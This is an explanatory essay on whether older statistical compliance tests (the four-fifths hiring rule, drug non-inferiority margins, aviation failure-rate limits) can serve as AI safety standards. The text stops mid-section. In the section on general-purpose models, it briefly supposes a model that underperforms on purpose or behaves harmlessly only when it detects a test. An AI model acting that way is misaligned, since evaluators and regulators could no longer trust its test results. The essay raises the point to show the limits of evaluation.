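# Reusing older statistical compliance tests as safety standards for AI

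## What a statistical compliance test asserts

A statistical compliance test compares a measurement with a fixed threshold to decide whether a product or practice passes. Labour regulators use such tests to look for discrimination in hiring, drug regulators to approve new medicines, and engineers to certify aircraft and nuclear plants. Over roughly the past decade, regulators, standards bodies and developers have applied the same tests to artificial intelligence, first to narrow programs that sort job applicants or read scans, and later to chatbots and the broad models behind them. The older tests depend on assumptions about what is being tested, and a pass means much less if those assumptions are false.

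Suppose a developer asks a chatbot 1,000 questions, each meant to draw out a harmful answer. The chatbot gives no harmful answers, and the developer declares it safe. What has the developer shown?

A chatbot that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test questions may still give them in use. If its true rate were one harmful answer in 10,000, it would have a clean run about 90% of the time. At one in 1,000 it would do so 37% of the time, and at one in 100 almost never. A clean run is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. The usual summary is that, with 95% confidence, the rate is below 0.3%, or about one in 334. For a service that handles a million such questions a day, a rate just under that bound would mean nearly 3,000 harmful answers daily.

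*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does the same calculation for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and gets a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur does not dismiss such tests, because for harms that occur once in a hundred attempts, about 300 clean answers are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. Rare harms are the problem, since the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the rarity.

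### Samples, intervals and errors

Statisticians call the full set of cases they want to know about the population, and the cases they examine the sample. The developer's sample is 1,000 questions with one answer each. The population is harder to describe. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test set from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Anyone who calls a chatbot "safe" is making a claim about the wider population. Accuracy across that population is more uncertain, because the test questions are only a sample of it.

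A chatbot's answers also vary because it usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that many more questions eventually produce a harmful answer when evaluators ask each one repeatedly instead of once.

A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample to show how far the sample's result might be from the true value. If the study were repeated many times, the method would produce ranges that include the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the method's long-run performance, not any single interval, and that it holds only if every assumption behind the calculation does. "Below 0.3%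 with 95% confidence" therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this chatbot's true value is below 0.3%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that people with advanced statistical training make that mistake too.

The null hypothesis is the claim an analyst retains unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The analyst measures that evidence with a P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions were true. If the P value falls below a cut-off fixed in advance, commonly 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant.

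That decision can be wrong in two ways. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a type II error is failing to reject one that is false. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

Suppose a regulator limits the chatbot's rate of harmful answers to 0.3%. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at or above this limit, and the chatbot passes if it answers all 1,000 questions without harm. A chatbot exactly at the limit would pass about 5% of the time, which is the type I error. A chatbot with a rate of 0.1%, a third of the limit, would give at least one harmful answer in 63% of such tests and fail, so the test's power for this acceptable product is only 37%. A longer test that tolerates a few failures would pass it more often, but would cost more.

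Comparing two models takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a test of AdvBench's size has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 0.5% harm rate and one with a 1% rate. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,679 questions for each model.

### The three tests

The four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it falls below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group:

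$$\text{adverse impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}} < 0.80$$

A non-inferiority test, which comes from drug trials, checks whether a new product is "not unacceptably worse" than one already in use, in the phrase of Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*. Write $C$ for the performance of the established product (the comparator), $T$ for that of the new one, and $M$ for the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the investigators declared tolerable before they saw the data. The new product passes if

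$$\text{upper end of the 95\% confidence interval for } (C - T) < M$$

A failure-rate limit, familiar from aviation and nuclear engineering, caps the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, mile, year or use. If nothing fails in $n$ trials, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the zero-failure bound, and the product passes if that bound is no higher than the limit $L$:

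$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \le L$$

The acceptance criterion consists of the threshold, its unit and its confidence level. For the chatbot, it might be "no more than 0.3% harmful answers per question, at 95% confidence". The four-fifths formula has a threshold but no confidence level.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a firm hires 8 of 10 male applicants and 4 of 10 female applicants. The adverse impact ratio is 0.50, below the 0.80 threshold. With so few applicants, though, chance could easily produce this gap. Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for small samples, gives a P value of 0.17. Now suppose a much larger firm hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.90, above the threshold, but the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance alone is below one in a billion. The small firm fails the ratio test and the large one passes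 because the formula does not include sample size.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) publishes the four-fifths (0.80) rule with exceptions in both directions. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count when they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. Quoting only the 0.80 threshold leaves out the part of the rule that deals with chance.

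A significance test puts that part back, and with it a presumption. The null hypothesis is that the groups have equal chances of selection, and it stands until the data show otherwise. US law has a similar starting point. As the law firm Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* explains, a plaintiff must first show that a practice has a disparate effect, and only then must the employer justify the practice as job-related and necessary. (The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule are themselves under attack. The Justice Department declared them unconstitutional in June 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House.)

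Non-inferiority tests start from the opposite assumption. In the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the comparator by at least the margin $M$ ($C - T \ge M$), and the maker needs enough evidence to reject it. Failure-rate limits work the same way when the maker must show that the rate is below the limit, as the chatbot's developer had to.

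In practice, the two tests differ in who benefits from a small sample. An employer with ten applicants in each group will rarely face a significant result, however unfair the procedure. A chatbot developer who tests ten questions and finds no failures gets an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, which no serious regulator would accept. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* notes that cutting the number of patients in a study makes an insignificant result more likely without making the two groups more alike. So "we found no significant difference between the new model and the old one" is a poor safety claim, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

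Suppose a program for reading scans finds 90% of tumours, its proposed replacement finds 89%, and the margin is five percentage points. In a medium-sized trial, the 95% interval for the loss might run from −2 to 4 points, and the replacement passes because the whole interval is below 5. In a small trial, the interval might run from −5 to 7, and the replacement fails with the same one-point loss. In a very large trial, it might run from 0.2 to 1.8, and the replacement passes even though it is demonstrably worse. FDA includes this last outcome among its worked scenarios. The method allows it because the margin is meant to permit a small loss, but "non-inferior" is easy to misread as "no worse".

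Putting the burden on the maker doesn't remove every incentive to test badly. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency warns that a trial with little ability to detect differences makes two treatments look more similar than they are, just as an exam that is too easy hides the difference between two students. This makes a false pass more likely. Enlarging the trial wouldn't fix the problem, because it would only make the misleading result more precise.

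The weight of the burden is a policy choice, and 95% is mostly a convention. Kaur instead derives the burden from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator initially considers an unacceptable harm rate and a rate half as high equally likely, and counts releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, the regulator needs 915 clean answers before approving, so the developer's 1,000 would be enough. At 0.1% the regulator needs 9,204, and at 0.01% it needs 92,097.

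### Five assumptions and a crate of bolts

The calculations so far assume that the 1,000 questions were the right kind of sample from the right kind of population. An inspector with a crate of 10,000 bolts can safely assume the same about her sample. If she picks 300 bolts at random, puts each under its rated load, and none breaks, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the bolts in the crate are bad. Her claim depends on five assumptions.

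1. There is a defined population of cases. The inspector can point to the crate and draw from all of it. A pollster who stops shoppers outside one supermarket can't do that for a country's voters.
2. The item is fixed. The bolts that go into the bridge are the ones that came in the crate. (Bolts rust, but slowly and in ways engineers can predict.) A restaurant that earns a good hygiene rating and then replaces its whole kitchen staff is no longer the restaurant that the inspector visited.
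3. Trials are independent: given the overall failure rate, one result is no help in predicting the next. Random draws from the crate come close enough. Ten members of one family, asked how they will vote, are worth fewer than ten separate opinions.
4. The comparator is stable. The inspector checks every bolt against the same steel gauge. A runner who measures progress by beating a training partner will be misled if the partner is getting slower.
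5. The item behaves the same when tested. A bolt carries a load in the testing press just as it does in the bridge. Drivers, on the other hand, slow down for speed cameras.

Not every test depends equally on all five. A stable comparator matters most for non-inferiority tests. The established drug must work about as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which EMA calls the constancy assumption. FDA points out that a trial without a placebo group can't check this directly. If the established drug had no effect in the new trial, matching it would not show that the new drug works.

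### Models that are not bolts

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks its developer did not list in advance. The model behind a typical chatbot, for example, can draft a contract, debug a program or discuss a rash. An adaptive system changes its behaviour after testing, through updates, further training, memory or new tools. The two categories overlap only partly. A hiring filter that retrains itself every month is adaptive but has a single purpose. A general-purpose model that its developer has frozen is not adaptive, though a product that adds memory to it may be.

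The first difficulty with a general-purpose model is that nobody can list everything people will ask it, so nobody can draw test questions from that list at random. Kaur argues that if all the harmful behaviour occurs on requests that users make constantly but the test questions hardly cover, a test that finds no harm is compatible with almost any rate of harm in use. To rule this out, the developer needs a separate reason to think that the test questions resemble real ones, and adding more questions from the same source doesn't supply it.

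Independence is also doubtful, because people who write test questions tend to reword a smaller number of templates. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineers, calls the resulting mistake pseudoreplication: the analyst counts a million data packets from one simulation run as a million experiments, when there was only one. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for milder cases. If questions come in families of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a family go together (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then $n$ questions carry about as much information as

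$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the developer's 1,000 questions were 100 templates in ten wordings each, with $\rho = 0.1$, they would be worth about 526. That would push the bound on harmful answers from 0.3% to nearly 0.6%, though Kaur treats this kind of substitution as a rough guide only.

An adaptive system is more likely to violate the assumption that the item stays fixed. The developer may test a model in March and ship an update in April. Or the model may stay the same while someone changes its scaffold (the prompts, tools and software that turn it into a working product or agent). A chatbot that could only write text during the test may later be able to send email and spend money. The comparator can also change, because a developer who compares each version with the previous one has a new comparator at every release.

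An AI product could still come close to the conditions of the bolt test. A bank could freeze a model, limit it to questions about opening hours and card fees, and sample from its own logs of what customers ask. But sampling couldn't establish whether the model behaves the same when tested as it does in use. Unlike a bolt in a press, a language model can respond to being tested, because it produces its answer from the text it is given, and that text may contain signs of a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a chatbot gives harmless answers whenever a question looks like a test, then 1,000 test questions without a harmful answer put a limit on its harm rate only for questions that look like tests.

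## 1971 to 2016: how the three tests were made and what they assumed

Employers, aircraft makers and drug companies can meet the five assumptions far more easily than a chatbot's developer can, though none of them meets all five. The tests' designers knew about most of the weak points and added exceptions and extra checks to each number.

### From *Griggs* to the four-fifths rule

In the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Congress banned employment discrimination but let employers keep using "any professionally developed ability test" that they did not design, intend or use to discriminate. Some employers concluded that any test written by a professional was lawful as long as they meant no harm by it, according to the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, the notice in which the government later published the four-fifths rule.

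Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required new employees to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests to work in any department but the lowest-paid. It had not seriously tried to find out whether either requirement predicted job performance. In the state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In an earlier case, 58% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants had passed a set of tests that included the same two. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. It held that the Civil Rights Act forbids not only open discrimination but also practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" (quoted in HR-Guide's *EEO*), even if the employer meant well. An employer can keep such a practice only if the business needs it.

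The Court did not say how large a gap between groups had to be to require an explanation from the employer, and lower courts disagreed. In 1975 one federal appeals court found a gap of 5.3% against 2.23% large enough, while another found 4.27% against 2.01% too small.

Employers wanted to know in advance which gaps would require them to justify a test, because doing so was expensive. They had to validate the test, which means showing that it is related to job performance. One validation study, of about 200 bus drivers, cost around $400,000. By one estimate, only 200 to 300 psychologists in the country were both qualified and available to do such work.

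California's Fair Employment Practice Commission appointed a committee of testing specialists in 1971 and published their guidelines, which contained the first official 80% rule, in October 1972. A gap between a protected group's acceptance rate and the rate for everyone else had to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level to count as an adverse effect. Even then, there was no adverse effect, "by definition", if the protected group's rate was at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. The 80% figure therefore began as a way to excuse small gaps that were statistically significant.

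By the end of 1976, federal agencies had two competing sets of guidelines. After President Carter took office, they negotiated a common text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in August 1978. In the wording that EEOC publishes, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact", while a higher rate "will generally not be". The Uniform Guidelines kept California's significance test only in the exceptions to this rule.

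Those exceptions are broader than most summaries suggest. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. For example, if a firm is known never to hire Black workers, only a few determined people may apply, and the ratio among them could look fine. A larger difference may not count if it rests on few people and is not statistically significant, or if a recruiting drive has brought in an unusual set of applicants. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period, or at results from other employers who use the procedure in the same way. If an employer keeps no records and employs few members of a group compared with the local labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

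The agencies stopped requiring statistical significance in every case because, as EEOC's *Questions & Answers* explains, a significance test will probably fail to confirm even a large real difference when an employer selects few people. They preferred a ratio that anyone could calculate, and accepted that it would sometimes raise false alarms.

### What the ratio misses

Small employers can easily fail the test by chance. If a firm has 10 male and 10 female applicants and hires five men and three women, its adverse impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, which clearly fails. With eight hires, the firm passes only if it hires four men and four women. If it chose the eight at random, it would get a split at least as uneven as five and three 65% of the time.

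Now take a company with 10,000 applicants in each group that hires 50% of the men and 41% of the women. The ratio is 0.82, which passes. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from one sample to another. With an overall hiring rate of 45.5%, the result is

$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.41}{\sqrt{0.455 \times 0.545 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)}} \approx 12.8$$

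Analysts conventionally call anything beyond about 2 significant, so chance is not a serious explanation here. If the company had hired women at the same rate as men, it would have hired 900 more women.

The exceptions cover both of these employers. For small numbers, EEOC suggests considering what would happen if one job had gone to a different person. In its example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would be higher, at 20% compared with 18.75%. The agencies would not normally act on a gap that one hire could reverse unless it persisted. For large numbers, they would calculate statistical significance even when the ratio is above 0.80.

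Medium-sized employers are harder to judge. With 100 applicants in each group and a true hiring rate of 40% for both, the ratio falls below 0.80 for one group or the other about one time in five. If one group's true rate is 70% of the other's, the employer still passes about a quarter of the time. Errors are also common when an employer has many applicants but hires few of them. With 1,000 applicants in each group and a true hiring rate of 4% for both, a fair procedure fails about three times in ten. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, written when the rule was new, gives similar calculations for two and three groups. It concludes that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and that fair procedures fail it "a substantial fraction of the time".

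The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts people selected or people rejected. For example, EEOC supposes that an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94 and the employer passes easily. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would treat the practice as having an adverse impact. The same problem would arise in any test of rare failures. A product that works 99% of the time for one group and 99.9% for another has a ratio of 0.99, though it fails the first group ten times as often.

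### After a failure

Failing the four-fifths test does not in itself break the law. In the 1978 notice, EEOC and the other agencies call the four-fifths figure a "rule of thumb" for directing their attention to serious discrepancies, and state that it is not a legal definition of discrimination. An employer who fails can drop or change the procedure, or justify it, normally through validation. The three accepted ways to validate a procedure are to show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test samples an important part of the work (a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job demands, such as leadership. The agencies also expect the employer to look for an equally good procedure with less adverse impact.

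An employer that passes can still be found to have discriminated, because other evidence can prove discrimination whatever the ratio. The agencies therefore deny that they tolerate "up to 20% discrimination". They did offer employers a concession, known as the bottom line, that they would not usually examine each step of a hiring process that passed as a whole. The Supreme Court limited the value of this concession in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), where it held that a good overall result does not excuse a discriminatory step that blocks people from going further.

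Courts never adopted the four-fifths figure as their test. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, find that judges mostly rely on significance tests and that a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish a disparate impact. Yet employers had a strong reason to stay above the line, since below it they faced the cost of validation and the risk of an investigation. A number meant to help officials choose cases became something for employers to aim at. (The federal government has since begun to abandon the Guidelines: its personnel office removed them from its own hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).)

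In the original setting, employers calculated the ratio from decisions they had already made about real applicants. They did not have to predict how a procedure would behave, or worry that it behaved differently during a test, because there was no separate test. Raghavan and Kim call this use retrospective, and contrast it with a software developer adjusting a product until it meets the ratio before anyone has used it.

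### One in a billion

Aviation's best-known safety number is older than *Griggs*. British regulators worked it out for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, starting in the 1960s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed in 1982. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the derivation in a few lines.

The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of these were due to the aircraft's systems, as opposed to causes such as pilot error. Concorde's systems should do no worse, so together they could cause at most one severe accident in ten million hours. To check that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the authority found impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each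 an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

A failure condition is a state that one or more faults can put the aircraft in, such as the loss of all control over pitch. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic condition separately. An aircraft with 100 of them, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophic systems failure about once in ten million flight hours, and accidents with other causes would add to that. The FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

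The accident rate and the one-tenth share were estimated only to the nearest power of ten, and nobody had a list of 100 failure conditions. The FAA treats the limit as approximate too, so a calculated rate up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. Less serious conditions have looser limits, at about one in ten million for those that could kill a few passengers and one in 100,000 for those that would significantly reduce safety margins.

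No manufacturer could show compliance by flying the aircraft and waiting. For a zero-failure bound of one in a billion at 95% confidence, it would need about three billion hours without the failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the rest. Consider a control function with two channels, either of which is enough to keep the aircraft flying. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the flight lasts an hour, the probability that both fail on the same flight is

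$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

That is ten times better than the limit. A manufacturer can test for one failure in 100,000 hours, for example by running 100 units for 3,000 hours each without a failure.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a maintenance mistake, the joint probability rises to about $10^{-7}$, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for shared causes by examining equipment installed close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and errors of design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several parts at once. This test depends more on independence than any other in the group, so the assumption gets more scrutiny here.

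Even a correct calculation is not enough. FAA's older and more basic requirement is fail-safe design, under which manufacturers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Manufacturers also cannot rely on a figure of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under this combination of numbers, fail-safe design and engineering judgement have had an acceptable service record. That record is good evidence for the combination but much weaker evidence for the number alone.

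The regulator also controls how far an aircraft can depart from what it approved. The FAA's finding applies to aircraft built to the approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures. Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. For complex electronics and software, whose errors don't follow the failure statistics of parts that wear out, the FAA relies on development assurance, which means checking how the manufacturer specified, designed and verified the system.

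The FAA's probability limits do not cover emergency exits and lighting, because evacuations differ so much that the agency could not settle on scenarios for a manufacturer to analyse. It requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead. Defining scenarios for a general-purpose AI model presents the same difficulty on a larger scale.

### How drug regulators build a margin

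Once doctors have an effective treatment for a serious disease, they can't ethically give half the patients in a trial a placebo, so investigators compare the new drug with the old one. A match proves little, though, if the old drug had no effect in that trial. FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials addresses this problem by setting the margin in two steps.

Investigators first estimate $M_1$, the effect over placebo that they can count on the old drug having in the new trial. They base the estimate on earlier placebo-controlled trials and, to be cautious, normally use the least favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, not the average. They then choose $M_2$, the largest part of $M_1$ that would be acceptable to lose, mainly by clinical judgement. In trials of cardiovascular drugs, they often set $M_2$ at half of $M_1$.

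FDA works through a real case. Warfarin, an old blood thinner, prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In six earlier trials taken together, patients on warfarin had 0.361 times as many strokes as patients on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527. The cautious reading is 0.527. Turned round, this means that patients on placebo had at least 1/0.527 = 1.898 times as many strokes as patients on warfarin, so $M_1$ is 1.898. A new drug with a stroke rate 1.9 times that of warfarin might be doing nothing at all. To keep half of warfarin's effect, FDA halves $M_1$ on a logarithmic scale, which for a ratio means taking the square root:

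$$M_2 = \sqrt{1.898} \approx 1.378$$

SPORTIF V, a trial with almost 4,000 patients, compared warfarin with a new drug called ximelagatran. Strokes and similar clots occurred at about 1.6% a year on the new drug and 1.2% on warfarin. The ratio was 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. For the trial to pass, the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.378. The upper end was also above $M_1$, so the trial could not even rule out that ximelagatran was no better than a placebo.

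The investigators had nevertheless declared success. Before the trial they had set a margin of two percentage points a year, and the interval for the difference ran only from −0.13 to 1.03 points. Two points may have sounded modest, but patients on warfarin turned out to have very few strokes. Adding two points to 1.2% gives 3.2%, or about 2.7 times the warfarin rate, which is well beyond $M_1$. So the same data passed with one margin and failed with another, and fixing the margin in advance did not make it a good one. (FDA turned ximelagatran down in 2004, with liver damage among its concerns.)

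$M_1$ is estimated from past trials, so using it in a new trial assumes constancy, meaning that the old drug still has the effect it had before. This assumption can fail even if the drug hasn't changed. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic, other treatments can improve and leave the old drug less to add, or the new trial can recruit patients with milder disease. If better care had cut warfarin's advantage until patients on placebo had only 1.3 times as many strokes as those on warfarin, a new drug could satisfy the 1.378 margin and still be worse than a placebo. Investigators who doubt constancy can reduce $M_1$, but how much to reduce it is a matter of judgement.

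A trial also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between treatments if there is one. Skipped pills, wrong diagnoses and careless measurement all make differences harder to detect. These problems hurt the manufacturer in an ordinary trial against placebo, because its drug will seem not to work, but they can help it in a non-inferiority trial, because they make the two drugs look alike.

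Antidepressants show how serious the problem can be. Roughly half of the trials that compare an effective antidepressant with a placebo fail to find a difference, often because many patients on placebo improve too. If two antidepressants perform equally in a trial without a placebo, the trial may have been unable to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. Where it is ethical, investigators can add a third group that receives a placebo. If the old drug does better than the placebo, they have direct evidence that the trial could detect an effect and don't have to rely on earlier trials alone.

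### Reference drift

A drug that passes a non-inferiority trial may become the comparator in the next trial. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last, the losses add up. Drug researchers call this biocreep, and the general name used here is reference drift.

In a hypothetical infection, 60% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with the original antibiotic. Regulators allow a new drug to lose half of that 20-point benefit, or 10 percentage points. A second drug cures 76%. In a trial with 600 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval for a four-point loss ends below 10, so the drug passes. A third drug, tested against the second, cures 72%, and three more follow at 68%, 64% and 60%. Each passes against its predecessor with the same 10-point margin, even though the last is no better than no treatment.

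A careful regulator would reduce the 10-point margin with each generation. The second drug adds only 16 points to the untreated rate, so a margin of half its effect would be 8 points. But this correction requires knowing each comparator's effect over placebo, and a drug approved through a non-inferiority trial may never have been tested against a placebo. It is safer to keep testing new drugs against the original for as long as its effect is well established. Limiting the total loss of effect relative to the original drug would serve the same purpose.

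### The five assumptions in each setting

Drift occurs when the assumption of a stable comparator fails. It doesn't affect the aircraft limit, because engineers compare a calculated rate with a fixed number, but it can affect the four-fifths rule, whose comparator can change every year. The other assumptions also hold to different degrees in the three settings.

| Assumption | Four-fifths rule | Aircraft failure-rate limit | Non-inferiority margin |
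|---|---|---|---|
| Defined population of cases | The people who applied for a particular job, usually over a year. Weaker if the employer has put some people off applying. | Flights within approved operating conditions, and a list of failure conditions. FAA omits the calculation for evacuations. | Patients who meet the trial's entry criteria and resemble those in the earlier placebo trials. |
| Fixed item | One selection procedure, given and scored in a standard way. Pooling several years of data depends on this. | An approved design with approved maintenance. Modifications require a new assessment. | A drug with a fixed composition and a stated dose. |
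| Independent trials | Only approximate, because applicants compete for the same jobs. The ratio itself takes no account of chance. | Essential when engineers multiply failure probabilities. They must search for shared causes. | Usually reasonable, since one patient's result rarely affects another's. Less so for infections that spread. |
| Stable comparator | The group with the highest selection rate, which can differ from year to year. | Not needed: the limit is a fixed number. | Essential, and impossible to check directly without a placebo group. Vulnerable to reference drift. |
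| Same behaviour when tested | No separate test: the employer counts real decisions. | Parts must fail in flight no more often than in testing, so test conditions must be at least as harsh. | The drug acts the same way, but patients in a trial may take it more reliably than patients at home. |

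## 1993 to 2026: failure-rate limits applied to software, driverless cars and aircraft

Engineers can test an aircraft's pumps and wiring and multiply their failure probabilities, because these parts wear out at measurable rates. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. As computers took over flight controls, engineers had to work out whether they could establish a program's reliability by running it for a long time and counting failures.

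### Three divided by *n*

The zero-failure bound comes from the chance of a clean run. If a program fails on any one trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

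Engineers can count hours or miles instead of trials, as long as the failure rate stays constant. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit, a test with no failures must last for 3 divided by that limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 if one failure occurs during the test and to 6.3 if two occur.

Showing that a system meets the aircraft limit of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Ten thousand machines running continuously would take 34 years to reach that total. A single failure would add another 1.7 billion hours to the requirement.

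### Two papers from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examined several ways around this arithmetic and rejected them all.

One way around it was to extrapolate from past failures. Programmers fix a bug and run the program until it fails again, and the gaps between failures usually get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this history and predicts how reliable the program is after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They then considered flight software that handles ten inputs a second and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, which means it can fail on no more than about three inputs in $10^{15}$. If the trend continued, the programmers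 would reach that rate after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the program would hardly ever fail by then.

Testing takes less time for systems that act rarely. If a program handles one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls don't get this reduction because they handle ten or more inputs a second.

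Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the system's chance of failing in any given hour could be as high as about 1%. In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. For very reliable software, no experiment of practical length could show whether versions fail independently. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence implies, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

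Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion. They showed that debugging has diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In one military-style command and control system, testers had to run the program nearly 12 times as long to increase its average time between failures by a factor of 3.6. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

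They also worked out what a clean run is worth to somebody with no other information. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so there is an even chance of a failure within the next $t_0$ hours. A program that has run cleanly for a year has a 50% chance of lasting another year. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the tester needs a billion clean hours first.

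Both papers are about what engineers can know before a system enters service. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a program might be that reliable, but think its makers couldn't know this until it had run for a very long time. Butler and Finelli see two unattractive options: relax the requirement to a level that testing can confirm, or stop trying to measure compliance by experiment.

### Rigour in place of a rate

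Aviation had already taken the second option. The committee behind DO-178, the industry's software standard, had looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors. Littlewood and Strigini report that it found none it could trust enough and set no numerical requirement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the people who later revised the standard were no more optimistic about predicting reliability from development data. Under the FAA's definitions, a design error may cause a failure but does not itself count as one.

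Manufacturers must do prescribed work rather than meet a failure-rate limit. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes how each function receives a development assurance level from A to E according to how bad its failure would be. Level A demands the most rigorous work.

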